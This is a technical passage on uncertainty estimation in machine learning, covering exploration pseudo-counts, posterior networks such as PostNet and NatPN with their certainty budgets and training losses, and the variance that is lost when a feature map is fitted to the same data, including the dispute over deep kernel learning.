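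A year later, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, replaced the simple density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the preceding ones. The network trained best with a constant learning rate, which is the problem case described above. They therefore multiplied log(ρ′/ρ) by 0.1/√n, where n is now the number of training steps. They also set negative values to zero, because the network sometimes gave a screen a lower probability after training on it. The table gives the highest scores of three agents on three games with rare rewards.

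| Game | No bonus | Bonus from simple density model | Bonus from PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Venture | 163 | 82 | 1,356 |

The bonus alone does not account for these gains, because the agents with a bonus also learned partly from the total reward of each game. In the hardest games, neither this change nor the bonus did much without the other. The constant 0.1 was also tuned. Raising it tenfold divides a large pseudo-count by about ten, yet the agents performed well over a wide range of values, so exploration evidently tolerates large errors in the scale of the count.

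Later comparisons were less favourable. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses on the same, stronger agent, training each version for 200 million frames. Pseudo-counts from the simple density model reached about 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, as good as newer bonuses. On the other hard-exploration games, no bonus was visibly better than taking an occasional random action. In a set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game but one. However, these results measure the value of an exploration bonus, which can fail even if the counts behind it are accurate.

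### Pseudo-counts from continuous densities

Bellemare and colleagues worked with states that can be listed one by one, and they left open whether the formula gives the right kind of count for continuous spaces. Feature vectors are continuous, and a density can exceed 1, which would make 1 − ρ′ negative. The remedy is to apply the formula to the probability of a small cell around x and let the cell shrink. The factor 1 − ρ′ then tends to 1, and

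N = 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1).

Only the ratio of the two densities matters, so the unit of volume cancels. Doubling every feature value no longer changes the count, provided the density model is rescaled in the same way. The results below are calculated directly from this formula.

**Kernel density estimates.** Let K₀ be the peak height of the bump that a kernel density estimate places on each observation, and p the density at x. An extra observation at x changes the density from p to (np + K₀)/(n + 1), so

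N = (n + 1)p/(K₀ − p) ≈ np/K₀

when p is much smaller than K₀. The missing volume is therefore 1/K₀. For a Gaussian bump of width h in d dimensions, it is (2πh²)^(d/2). Equivalently, an observation at x counts as 1, and an observation elsewhere counts as the height of its bump at x divided by the peak height.

The pseudo-count can agree with the equivalent count of a Gaussian process even in scale. If the noise variance is large compared with the prior variance times the number of nearby observations, each observation reduces the variance almost independently of the others and counts as the square of its prior correlation with x. A density estimate whose bumps have the shape of this squared correlation gives the same total. For the kernel exp(−r/ℓ) in one dimension, the bump is exp(−2r/ℓ) and the missing volume is exactly one lengthscale. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of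 4, one observation per lengthscale gives a pseudo-count of 1 and an equivalent count of 0.90. At 100 observations per lengthscale, the pseudo-count is 100 but the equivalent count is only 25, as in the earlier table, because a sum of bumps does not account for redundancy among observations.

**A Gaussian with a fixed covariance.** Suppose next that the density is a Gaussian and only its mean changes with new data. An observation at Mahalanobis distance d moves the mean 1/(n + 1) of the way towards x, so the distance shrinks to dn/(n + 1). The log density at x then rises by about d²/n, and

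N ≈ n/d²

as long as d² is much smaller than n. This is the equivalent count of linear regression without an intercept and with a flat prior, which follows from the variance formula that Park and Blei rearranged, if the features have mean zero. The odd centre of that model reappears as well. An observation at the mean does not move the mean, so the pseudo-count there is infinite.

**A Gaussian with a changing covariance.** If the covariance is refitted too, an extra observation at x also widens the Gaussian in the direction of x and narrows it slightly in every other direction. With D features, the exact change in log density is

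½[d²(1 + d²)/(n + 1 + d²) + D log((n + 1)/n) − log(1 + d²/(n + 1))].

For large n this is about (d⁴ + D)/(2n), so

N ≈ 2n/(d⁴ + D).

The table gives values of the exact expressions for n = 1,000 and two features. The last column gives the large-n equivalent count for a regression with an intercept, the features, and all their squares and products, again with a flat prior and Gaussian features.

| Mahalanobis distance | Pseudo-count, only mean refitted | Pseudo-count, mean and covariance refitted | Equivalent count, quadratic regression |
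|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,001 | 667 | 400 |
| 3 | 111 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 27 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

At distance 6, linear regression with an intercept also gives 27, whereas N × density gives 0.0000024. The pseudo-counts are too high near the centre because the density model has no equivalent of an intercept. Further out, each pseudo-count closely matches a Bayesian regression.

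The match has a general explanation. A fitted Gaussian is determined by the averages of the features and, if the covariance is also fitted, of their squares and products. For large n, adding an observation at x changes the log density there by 1/n times the squared Mahalanobis distance of x in the space of these averaged quantities. Bayesian regression on the same quantities, centred and without an intercept, has a posterior variance at x of σ²/n times that squared distance. The change in log density is therefore much closer to posterior variance than the density itself is. The density falls exponentially with squared distance, but the pseudo-count, like the equivalent count, falls only as a power of the distance.

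The difference is greatest in high dimensions. The typical input with 64 features had a density about 10⁻¹⁴ of the peak. With 50,000 training inputs, its pseudo-count is about 780 if only the mean changes and about 24 if the covariance changes too.

A pseudo-count still depends on how its density model generalizes, which Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge they did not address. Midway between two equal clusters, a single Gaussian with a fixed covariance gives an infinite count, while a kernel estimate with narrow bumps gives a count near zero. Linear regression and a Gaussian process with a short lengthscale likewise give different posterior variances there, because they generalize differently.

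### Counts without a density model

Later work tends to estimate counts directly. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object that deriving counts from a density requires the density to be normalized, a state's density never to fall after a visit, and the model to be updated exactly once per visit. They instead attach a new list of random labels, each +1 or −1, to every visit and train a network to predict the labels from the state. The best prediction for a state with n visits is the average of its n lists. This average has variance 1/n, so the count can be estimated from it, as in the first section.

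In a test on images of a grid world where the true counts were known, the coin-flip network's bonuses were close to the correct 1/√n after 100,000 steps. PixelCNN's bonuses had the wrong scale and were about the same for states visited once and states visited 25 times, so they didn't reliably rank states by visit count either. But better counts did not always improve play. On the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, all the exploration methods performed similarly.

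Lobel and colleagues report that a linear predictor recovers ordinary counts when each state has its own feature. For linear predictors in general, the method computes a posterior variance. A least-squares prediction at x is a weighted sum of the labels. Because the labels are independent with variance 1, the expected square of the prediction is the sum of the squared weights, zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹z. This is the leverage score, or v(x)/σ² under a flat prior, so its reciprocal is the equivalent count. The agreement fails in directions that the training features don't span. There the minimum-norm least-squares solution predicts zero, which implies an infinite count. Lobel and colleagues observed a similar effect in neural networks, which tended to give very different states a bonus close to zero. They corrected it by adding the output of a fixed random network, which plays the role of a prior variance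 and is scaled so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1.

Work on language models has largely followed this route. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) judges neural density models impractical for favouring rarely tried responses and uses coin-flip counts instead. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) attaches a linear coin-flip predictor to a language model's hidden states and uses its counts in place of visit counts when searching through lines of reasoning. The predictor takes these features as fixed, so the linear result applies, apart from the effects of incomplete training. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) considers plain counts unsuited to large decision spaces and discusses elliptical bonuses, which come from the theory of linear models and use the ridge leverage score itself.

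## Posterior networks: flow densities as Dirichlet counts

Charpentier and colleagues introduced the Posterior Network, or PostNet, in 2020. This classifier outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities in a single pass and is trained without unfamiliar inputs. It makes the most direct conversion from density to count, multiplying the density by the number of training observations and taking the missing volume to be 1.

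### From an input to a Dirichlet distribution

An encoder network maps the input x to a latent feature vector z, which has six entries by default. Each class c has its own normalizing flow, which gives the density p(z|c) of that class at z. The default is a radial flow, which starts from a Gaussian and reshapes it by repeatedly stretching or squeezing space around a centre. The flows have 80 parameters per class, which adds almost nothing to the size of an image classifier.

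If N_c training inputs belong to class c, the evidence for that class is

β_c = N_c × p(z|c).

PostNet adds the evidence to a flat prior, so the Dirichlet parameter for class c is α_c = 1 + β_c. The network predicts the class with the largest parameter. With C classes, the parameters sum to α₀ = C + N p(z), where p(z) is the density of latent vectors across all classes. Charpentier and colleagues treat a low α₀ as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

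The example below has one latent feature and two classes, A and B, with 500 training inputs each. Suppose the flows have learned Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 for A and at +2 for B.

| Input | z | Dirichlet parameters (A, B) | Mean probability of A | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | −2 | 200.5, 1.07 | 0.995 | 0.000026 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 28.0, 28.0 | 0.5 | 0.0044 |
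| Unfamiliar | 8 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The ambiguous inputs near z = 0 and the unfamiliar ones at z = 8 get the same prediction for different reasons. Near z = 0 the training data contained both classes, so there is good evidence that they are equally likely. The variance there is 19 times smaller than at z = 8, where there is practically no evidence.

At the common input, z = −2, the flat prior pulls the prediction toward uniform. The two class densities imply a probability of 0.0003 for class B, but PostNet's mean is 0.0053, nearly all of it from class B's single prior count. With ten classes, the prior would hold ten counts, and the same evidence would give class A a probability of only 0.957. The scale of the evidence therefore affects the predictions as well as their uncertainty.

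### The training loss

For a training input with label y, PostNet minimizes

ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) − λ × (entropy of the Dirichlet distribution).

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large arguments. The difference ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) is the expected cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability of the correct class) over the Dirichlet distribution. (The paper's appendix prints it with the opposite sign.) Entropy is higher for a more spread-out distribution, so the last term discourages certainty. Charpentier and colleagues set its weight λ to 10⁻⁵ and report that the results depend little on λ.

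With two classes and n units of evidence, all for the correct class, the expected cross-entropy is 1/(n + 1). It falls from 1 at n = 0 to 0.1 at n = 9 and 0.01 at n = 99. More evidence at a training input keeps lowering this term, and the entropy term, with such a small weight, does little to limit that evidence.

Since p(z|c) integrates to one, the evidence for class c integrates to N_c over the latent space, so raising it at training inputs must lower it elsewhere. Charpentier and colleagues call this fixed total a certainty budget. For a class with 500 inputs, the region with evidence above 10 can have a volume of at most 50. The earlier Prior Networks output Dirichlet parameters directly and have no such budget, so training them requires examples of unfamiliar inputs to show where evidence should be low. But the budget only limits how much of the latent space can have high evidence, not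 which inputs the encoder maps there.

The loss also changes what the flow learns. Ordinary density estimation maximizes the average log density, which recovers the true class density if the flow is flexible enough. Minimizing the average of 1/(n + 1) with total evidence fixed instead makes n + 1 proportional to the square root of the true density. This is because, at the optimum, a little extra evidence must lower the loss equally wherever it is added, and the reduction at a point is proportional to the true density there divided by (n + 1)². A region a hundred times denser than another therefore gets only about ten times the evidence. This calculation assumes a fixed encoder and well-separated classes, and ignores the entropy term. Under these assumptions, evidence still rises with density, but it is no longer the number of training inputs per unit of volume.

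### One flow and a separate decoder

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, extended the method to targets other than classes. Their model, NatPN, predicts the target from z with a linear decoder and computes the evidence n with a single flow. PostNet computes both the prediction and the evidence from the same class densities, so an error in a flow also distorts the prediction.

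NatPN works for any target whose distribution belongs to the exponential family, which includes class labels, normally distributed quantities and counts. For these targets, a conjugate prior acts like a set of n_prior earlier observations with average χ_prior, and new observations simply shift the average. NatPN treats the decoder's output χ as the average of n imaginary observations:

χ_post = (n_prior χ_prior + n χ) / (n_prior + n).

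In classification, χ is the list of predicted class probabilities and n_prior is the number of classes, which again gives a flat Dirichlet prior plus evidence. For a normal target, χ holds the averages of the target and of its square, which determine its mean and variance.

Suppose the target is the number of bicycles rented in an hour, the prior counts as one observation with a rate of 1, and the decoder predicts a rate of 50. The posterior variance of the rate is its posterior mean divided by n_prior + n.

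| Evidence n | Posterior mean rate | Posterior variance of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The input with no evidence has the lowest variance, because the prior mean rate is low and uncertainty about a count's rate grows with the rate. For this kind of target, more evidence does not always mean lower posterior variance. Charpentier and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring epistemic uncertainty with the evidence instead of the variance.

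They train all parts jointly with the same kind of loss. On most datasets they also fit the flow alone by maximum likelihood, before and after the joint stage. The final flow is then an ordinary density estimate, so the square-root effect should largely disappear.

### The certainty budget and the unit of the count

NatPN calculates evidence by multiplying a certainty budget by the density p(z). PostNet sets the budget to N, the number of training inputs, but Charpentier and colleagues found that this worked less reliably as the number of latent dimensions, H, grew. If latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian, the average density at a latent vector is 1/(4π)^(H/2), which is 1/158 for H = 4 and about 1/620,000,000 for H = 16. With 40,000 training images and H = 16, a budget of N would give the average image only 0.00006 units of evidence, so the prior would almost entirely determine the posterior.

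The appendix of the 2021 paper compares five budgets. The table gives their results for H = 4 with a flow of eight radial layers. The third column is the average evidence the budget would give if the latent vectors followed a standard Gaussian. The datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10.

| Budget | Value for H = 4 | Average evidence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
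| 1 | 1 | 0.006 | 61.9% | 42.7% |
| e^(H/2) | 7.4 | 0.05 | 78.1% | 68.5% |
| e^H | 55 | 0.35 | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| (4π)^(H/2) | 158 | 1 | 93.6% | 86.3% |
| N | 48,000 or 40,000 | about 300 or 250 | 99.3% | 88.0% |

Accuracy rises with the budget on both datasets. A flat prior cannot change which class has the highest probability, so the low accuracies at small budgets must have arisen in training, where the loss barely depends on the decoder's output when evidence is weak. With H = 16, every budget gave more than 99% on MNIST. In 16 dimensions, halving every latent coordinate multiplies the density by 65,536, so training can compensate for a small budget by slightly shrinking the latent vectors.

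For their main results, Charpentier and colleagues chose among the three budgets that depend on H. Both reported models have H = 16, but the MNIST model has a budget of e^(H/2), or 2,981, while the CIFAR-10 model has a budget of e^H, or 8.9 million. The budget per training image is therefore about 0.06 for MNIST and 222 for CIFAR-10. These numbers are the assumed volumes in the formula count = N × density × volume.

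The unit of NatPN's evidence is therefore closer to a multiple of the average density than to an observation, so there is no basis for reading n = 50 as fifty observations. The multiple is chosen to give the evidence a workable size next to the prior. The three budgets that depend on H also leave out N, so these models have the same defect in rate as a plain normalized density.

### Inputs far from the data

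Charpentier and colleagues prove that NatPN's evidence vanishes far from the data. The theorem covers encoders built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which divide the input space into finitely many regions and apply an affine map, Vx + a, within each. It assumes that every matrix V has linearly independent rows and that the density has bounded derivatives. Under these assumptions, for almost any input x, the density at the latent vector of δx tends to zero as δ goes to infinity.

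A ray from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there, so the latent vector then moves along a straight line to infinity. The density must fall to zero along that line. Otherwise, it would stay above some fixed level at points further and further out, its bounded slope would keep it high in a ball around each of them, and it would integrate to more than one. Charpentier and colleagues show directly that the density falls to zero for mixtures of Gaussians and radial flows.

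The conclusion holds only in the limit along rays from the origin, and it gives no distance at which the evidence becomes negligible. By contrast, for the squared-exponential Gaussian process described earlier, 1,000 observations could reduce the variance four lengthscales away by at most about 0.0001.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so no ordinary image lies far out along a ray, and the theorem does not cover an unfamiliar image whose pixel values are normal. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the latent vector has 16, so within a region an image can change in at least 3,056 independent directions without affecting its evidence. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge a practical form of this limit. A network trained to classify shapes may ignore colour, and would then probably fail to detect a change of colour.

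### Experiments

Both papers test whether low evidence identifies unfamiliar inputs. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, scaled to a maximum of 100, with familiar inputs as the positive class. Random scoring would give an area equal to the percentage of familiar inputs in the test mix, so results from different datasets are not comparable.

In the 2020 paper, Charpentier and colleagues tested PostNet on Sensorless Drive, a table of 58,509 motor-current measurements in 11 classes. They left two classes out of training and used them as the unfamiliar data. PostNet led with a score of 88.7, against 50.6 for the variance of an ensemble of ten networks and 40.6 for dropout. Its accuracy on the familiar classes was 98.0%, compared with the ensemble's 99.4%.

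The results on images were more mixed. With a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, PostNet's evidence scored 72.8 on house numbers and the ensemble's variance scored 55.2, but the ensemble's highest class probability scored 77.8. With a larger network and the standard data split, the evidence and the ensemble's variance were almost level at 75.6 and 75.1, while the ensemble's highest class probability reached 80.1.

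PostNet was clearly better on images with pixel values left at 0 to 255 instead of rescaled to 0 to 1. On unscaled images of Japanese characters, a digit classifier's evidence scored 100 and the ensemble's variance scored 42. The later theorem covers this kind of input.

Charpentier and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of PostNet. The second dataset in the table, Segment, has 2,310 image regions in seven classes, with the class "sky" left out of training. The numbers in the table are detection scores based on evidence.

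| Version | Sensorless Drive | Segment |
|---|---|---|
| Complete PostNet, joint training | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy loss | 82.6 | 95.9 |
| Flow trained after the encoder | 71.8 | 99.9 |
| No flow | 31.2 | 35.5 |

The flow made the largest difference by far. Joint training improved the evidence a lot on Sensorless Drive but made it slightly worse on Segment, so these results do not show a general benefit to the evidence. Joint training still raised accuracy on Segment from 93.9% to 96.5%. Training the flow afterwards also required a batch normalization layer to standardize the latent vectors. Without this layer, accuracy fell below 20% on both datasets.

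They also compared two kinds of flow, radial and inverse autoregressive, with a mixture of Gaussians. An inverse autoregressive flow transforms each latent coordinate based on the earlier ones and has more parameters than a radial flow. All three densities below have size six, which for the mixture means six components.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Radial flow | Autoregressive flow | Mixture of Gaussians |
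|---|---|---|---|
| Segment, sky | 98.1 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Sensorless Drive, two classes | 88.7 | 86.5 | 60.6 |
| MNIST, Japanese characters | 94.6 | 90.6 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 72.8 | 69.7 | 56.0 |

The mixture was also the least accurate classifier on every dataset except MNIST, where all three densities gave about 99%, and its training was less stable. Its lower scores may therefore reflect difficulties in joint training as much as the shape of the density. We cannot tell from this test how a mixture would perform on features that are already fixed, which is how Mukhoti and colleagues use their Gaussians.

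The 2021 paper repeated some of these comparisons with new networks and an ensemble of five. The last row comes from a regression model trained only on summer data to predict hourly bicycle rentals.

| Unfamiliar data | NatPN | PostNet | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive, two classes | 79.5 | 92.6 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 77.8 | 79.2 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10, celebrity faces | 76.9 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
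| CIFAR-10, unscaled images | 94.9 | 92.3 | 89.2 |
| Bicycle rentals, winter | 55.0 | n/a | 42.5 |

The posterior networks kept their large lead on Sensorless Drive, but the stronger ensemble was now better at detecting house numbers. NatPN was nearly five times faster than the ensemble, processing a batch of 4,096 images in 76 milliseconds compared with the ensemble's 362 milliseconds.

The CIFAR-10 results for NatPN may be optimistic. Of the 60 combinations of dimension, budget and flow in the appendix, the one in the main table had the highest evidence scores on both house numbers and faces. If Charpentier and colleagues chose it for those scores, the comparison favours NatPN.

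In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2025) tested several networks that output Dirichlet parameters, including DAEDL, a related method that uses feature density when it makes predictions. Their main results do not include PostNet or NatPN. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, DAEDL scored 85.5 and the standard evidential network, which uses no density, scored 79.1. Yoon and Kim's own method, which also uses no density, scored 91.2.

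They then made some CIFAR-10 classes much rarer than others. With heavy imbalance, DAEDL fell to 51.0, slightly below the standard network's 52.0. A density assigns little evidence to members of rare classes, which makes them harder to separate from unfamiliar images. This need not be an error in a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because the model has had fewer examples of those classes to learn from. The test nevertheless penalizes any method that assigns them higher uncertainty.

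### When the evidence gives a true posterior

Detection tests depend only on how the evidence ranks inputs, but reading the output as a Bayesian posterior also depends on the size of the evidence. Suppose a cell of latent space has a volume of 1 and every input in it has the same class probabilities. The exact posterior for those probabilities is then a flat Dirichlet prior updated with the class counts in the cell. If the density is about constant across the cell, N_c × p(z|c) is close to the expected count for class c. PostNet's update is therefore exact, up to sampling error, if a unit of volume is the right neighbourhood and the inputs in it share one label distribution.

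The ambiguous input in the first example fails the second condition. PostNet gives it 54 units of evidence because the density at z = 0 implies 54 training inputs per unit of length. But the true probability of class A drops from 0.88 to 0.12 between z = −0.5 and z = 0.5, so many of those inputs provide little evidence about the probability at z = 0. The probability drops only from 0.55 to 0.45 between z = −0.05 and z = 0.05, but that interval contains only about five training inputs.

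A model that correctly assumes more about how the probability varies can use more of the data. Logistic regression assumes that the logit is linear in z, which is true here. With a flat prior and the Gaussian approximation described earlier, its posterior at z = 0 is as precise as 69 observations at that point would make it. The same 1,000 inputs are therefore worth about 5, 54 or 69 observations, depending on the assumed neighbourhood. PostNet's figure of 54 is close to logistic regression's 69 only because of the units. Doubling the latent coordinate would halve PostNet's figure to 27, while logistic regression with a flat prior would still give 69.

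At a fixed density, PostNet's evidence grows in proportion to N because the volume stays at 1. For the Gaussian process with kernel exp(−r/ℓ) in one dimension, a hundredfold increase in data raised the equivalent count only from 25 to 279, because extra data also narrow the neighbourhood. In the reported NatPN models, the evidence does not grow with N.

### Does minimizing the loss give the right uncertainty?

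PostNet and NatPN belong to a family of methods, often called evidential deep learning, that train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities. A central objection to these methods is that the training data contain labels, not class probabilities, so the data do not directly show how uncertain the network should be about those probabilities.

Yoon and Kim summarize three versions of the objection. Bengs and colleagues showed from 2022 on that the usual losses are not strictly proper scoring rules. A strictly proper rule gives the best expected score only to the correct answer. Without one, the uncertainty need not vanish as data accumulate. In 2024, Jürgens and colleagues found that the regularized losses impose a fixed amount of uncertainty, so the outputs are meaningful only relative to one another. The same year, Shen and colleagues argued that the loss trains the network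 towards a target that does not depend on sample size.

PostNet's loss makes this last problem easy to see. Imagine a network that can output any Dirichlet distribution at x, and let f_c be the fraction of the training labels at x that belong to class c. The loss is lowest at

α_c = 1 + f_c/λ.

The total evidence is 1/λ, or 100,000 for λ = 10⁻⁵, whether x appeared once or a million times in training. The true posterior after m observations has α_c = 1 + m f_c, so minimizing the loss recovers it only when λ = 1/m.

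The mismatch comes from how often the loss subtracts the entropy term. With a flat prior, Bayes' rule is equivalent to minimizing the sum of m expected cross-entropies minus a single entropy. The training loss instead subtracts a weighted entropy for every observation, so the balance between fit and spread stays the same as data accumulate. With a weight of 1, for which Charpentier and colleagues relate the loss to standard variational inference, x would get one unit of evidence however many labels it had.

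A normalized density blocks this solution if the latent vectors are fixed. The evidence for class c then has a fixed total of N_c, so the flow cannot give every training input 100,000 units unless the inputs already lie close enough together in latent space. With a fixed encoder and a flow fitted by maximum likelihood, the evidence at a typical input grows with N. The loss does not affect this evidence, so the objection no longer applies, although the volume must still be chosen.

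Joint training makes this possible again because the encoder can move the latent vectors. For every member of a 500-input class to reach 100,000 units of evidence, the class has to fit into a volume of 500/100,000, or 0.005. In six dimensions, that is a cube with sides of 0.41. Batch normalization fixes the overall spread of the latent vectors, but still allows each class to form a cluster that small. PostNet's low sensitivity to λ suggests that in practice training stopped well short of this target. This is only weak support, however, because most of the experiments measured rankings, which don't change when the evidence is rescaled.

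Yoon and Kim's reply is partly empirical. Their network replaces the single Dirichlet distribution with a mixture of Dirichlets, one per class, and learns how much weight and extra evidence each gets. For a digit that could be a 7 or a 9, the mixture can place a separate peak near each answer, whereas a single Dirichlet has to spread its probability around one peak. They also train on squared error instead of cross-entropy and drop the entropy term.

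To test the result, Yoon and Kim trained on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the epistemic uncertainty over a fixed test set. With more data, the uncertainty fell steadily for their method but showed no consistent trend for the standard evidential network or the density-based DAEDL. So using a density was not enough to make uncertainty fall with more data. The test checks only the direction of the change, so the uncertainty could still fall far too fast or too slowly for a posterior variance. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method still needs external regularization to control epistemic uncertainty, and they call for a training objective that is stable without it.

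## What is lost when the feature map is fitted to the same data

All the variances so far are calculated for a fixed feature map. In a trained network, the map is estimated from the training data, and other maps may fit those data equally well. Neither a feature density nor a posterior variance under one map includes this uncertainty about the map.

### Uncertainty within a map and between maps

The law of total variance separates the two sources. Let g be a feature map, and let m_g(x) and v_g(x) be the posterior mean and variance of f(x) under that map. Averaging over maps according to their posterior probability gives

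full posterior variance = E[v_g(x)] + Var[m_g(x)].

The within-map term, E[v_g(x)], is the average variance given a map. The between-map term, Var[m_g(x)], measures how much the predictions of plausible maps differ.

Suppose each input has two measurements, a and b, which are always equal in the training data. Fifty inputs have a = b = 1 and outcomes that average 1, and fifty have a = b = −1 and outcomes that average −1. Feature map A returns a, and feature map B returns b. The model's output is the feature times a single weight with prior variance 1, and the outcomes have noise variance 1. The two maps give the same feature value for each training input, so they fit equally well, and if they were equally probable before training, they remain so afterwards.

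For a new input with a = 1 and b = −1, map A predicts 0.99 and map B predicts −0.99. Under either map, the posterior variance is 0.0099, the equivalent count is 100, and half the training inputs have exactly the new input's feature value. But the full posterior variance is 0.0099 + 0.980 = 0.990, barely below the prior variance of 1, and the equivalent count is 0.01.

More data of the same kind would reduce only the within-map term. With 10,000 observations, that term falls to 0.0001 and the between-map term stays at about 1. Distinguishing the maps requires observations at inputs where a and b differ.

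A map that kept both measurements would have revealed the problem. The difference a − b is zero throughout the training data, so the weight on that direction would keep its prior variance, and the posterior variance at the new input would be 2. A density over both measurements would also be low there. More generally, training can produce a map that gives an unfamiliar input the same features as familiar ones, and no density or variance computed from those features can then tell them apart.

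### Labels now affect the variance

In regression with known noise, the variance under a fixed map depends only on where the inputs lie. When the map is unknown, the variance also depends on the outcomes. In the example, observing an outcome of 1 at the new input favours map A and lowers the between-map term from 0.98 to 0.42, while an outcome of 0 favours neither map and lowers the term only to 0.96. If all the training outcomes had been twice as large, the full variance would be 3.9, well above its prior value, which can't happen with a fixed map and known noise.

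When training selects a single feature map, the labels affect the posterior variance by influencing which map is selected. Suppose 1,000 inputs have two independent measurements, each with standard deviation 1. If the labels depend only on the first measurement, the network may keep only that one. The earlier formula for linear regression with an intercept then gives a posterior variance of 0.001σ² for an input that is average on the first measurement but six standard deviations from the mean on the second. If the labels had depended only on the second measurement and the network had kept only that one, the variance would be 0.037σ².

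This would matter less if training hardly changed the features. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) argues that last-layer features should stay "rather constant" because the output weights change most. That is only an expectation about typical training, and it does not fit the deep-kernel experiments described below.

### Evidence from contraction

An encoder trained together with its density can raise the evidence without new data by shrinking the latent coordinates. With PostNet's default of six latent dimensions, halving every coordinate multiplies the evidence by 64 once the flow has adjusted.

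Batch normalization gives each latent coordinate mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch, which prevents this uniform shrinking but still lets each class contract. With one coordinate and two equal classes centred at −m and m, the within-class standard deviation s only has to satisfy m² + s² = 1. The table assumes that each class has 500 training inputs and a Gaussian density.

| Within-class standard deviation | Class centres | Evidence at a class centre |
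|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±0.6 | 249 |
| 0.1 | ±0.995 | 1,995 |
| 0.01 | ±0.99995 | 19,947 |

If six coordinates all separate the classes in this way, going from the first row to the second raises the evidence by a factor of 8⁶, about 262,000, instead of 8. Batch normalization also doesn't constrain the correlations between coordinates. Two coordinates with a correlation of 0.999 have a joint density 22 times higher at their mean than two uncorrelated ones.

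The posterior variance of linear regression is less vulnerable. With an intercept and a flat prior, the leverage scores of the training inputs add up to the number of fitted coefficients, which is D + 1 for D features. The average variance at the training inputs is therefore σ²(D + 1)/N, however the encoder arranges the features. For a Gaussian process with a fixed lengthscale, the average variance does depend on the arrangement. If 200 inputs lie many lengthscales apart, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the variance at each is 0.2. If the encoder moves them all to one point, the variance there is 0.0012.

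### Training inputs look more familiar than new ones

Training features can have a higher fitted density than new features of the same kind, even if the map is fixed in advance. Suppose we fit a Gaussian to 5,000 vectors with 512 features, about what one class of CIFAR-10 provides in a common network. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the training vectors is exactly 512. For new vectors from the same distribution, if it is Gaussian, the average is

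D(N + 1)/(N − D − 2) = 571.

The log density is therefore lower by 29 on average, which corresponds to a density about six trillion times smaller. For linear regression on the same features, the average posterior variance rises only from 0.103σ² to 0.114σ². The two measures still rank inputs alike, so with either one, a threshold that flags the least familiar 5 per cent of training inputs would flag more than half of the new ones. The threshold therefore has to be set using held-out inputs.

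For a fixed map, dividing the variance at a training input by one minus the input's leverage gives the variance without that input's own observation. This correction needs no held-out data, and the corrected variance averages 0.114σ² here. But if the input also helped to train the map, the correction doesn't remove its influence on the map.

Experiments by Ober and colleagues indicate how large this remaining influence can be. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, their pretrained deep kernel classified essentially every training image correctly but only 79% of test images. Both sets go through the same output layer, so the features of test images must be distributed differently within their classes. When they trained a deep kernel from scratch to predict age from photographs of faces, the error on the normalized age was 0.04 on the training data and 0.40 on the test data. The experiments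 measured predictions, not densities, but they show that closeness among training features can be a poor guide to new inputs.

### The dispute over deep kernels

A cautious way to fit a Bayesian last layer is to train the network normally, freeze its features and use the marginal likelihood to choose the few remaining settings. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) argues for using the marginal likelihood to fit the hidden weights as well, since they also affect it, but warns that this is difficult. Deep kernel learning usually does this, and its advocates expected the log-determinant penalty to prevent overfitting.

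Ober and colleagues tested this on 200 observations of a function of one variable. A network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units reduced each input to two features, and a squared-exponential kernel compared those features. This deep kernel gave a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, while an ordinary Gaussian process on the raw inputs gave a smooth fit. The deep kernel also overfitted more than the same kind of network trained on squared error. They examined two inputs, and each had a prior correlation close to 1 with every other input. Fits with less correlation had a lower marginal likelihood.

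Their explanation involves the signal variance, σ_f², which multiplies the whole kernel. Write the kernel matrix as σ_f²R, where R holds the prior correlations, and the noise variance as σ_f²η. The data-fit term of the log marginal likelihood is then

−yᵀ(R + ηI)⁻¹y / (2σ_f²),

and the complexity penalty contributes

−(N/2) log σ_f² − ½ log|R + ηI|.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ_f² to zero gives σ_f² = yᵀ(R + ηI)⁻¹y/N. Substituting this back makes the data-fit term −N/2 for every kernel. With 200 observations that is −100, about where the data-fit term settled in Ober and colleagues' training runs. They conclude that the complexity penalty accounts for any remaining difference between kernels, and that a flexible network can reduce the penalty by making all the inputs highly correlated.

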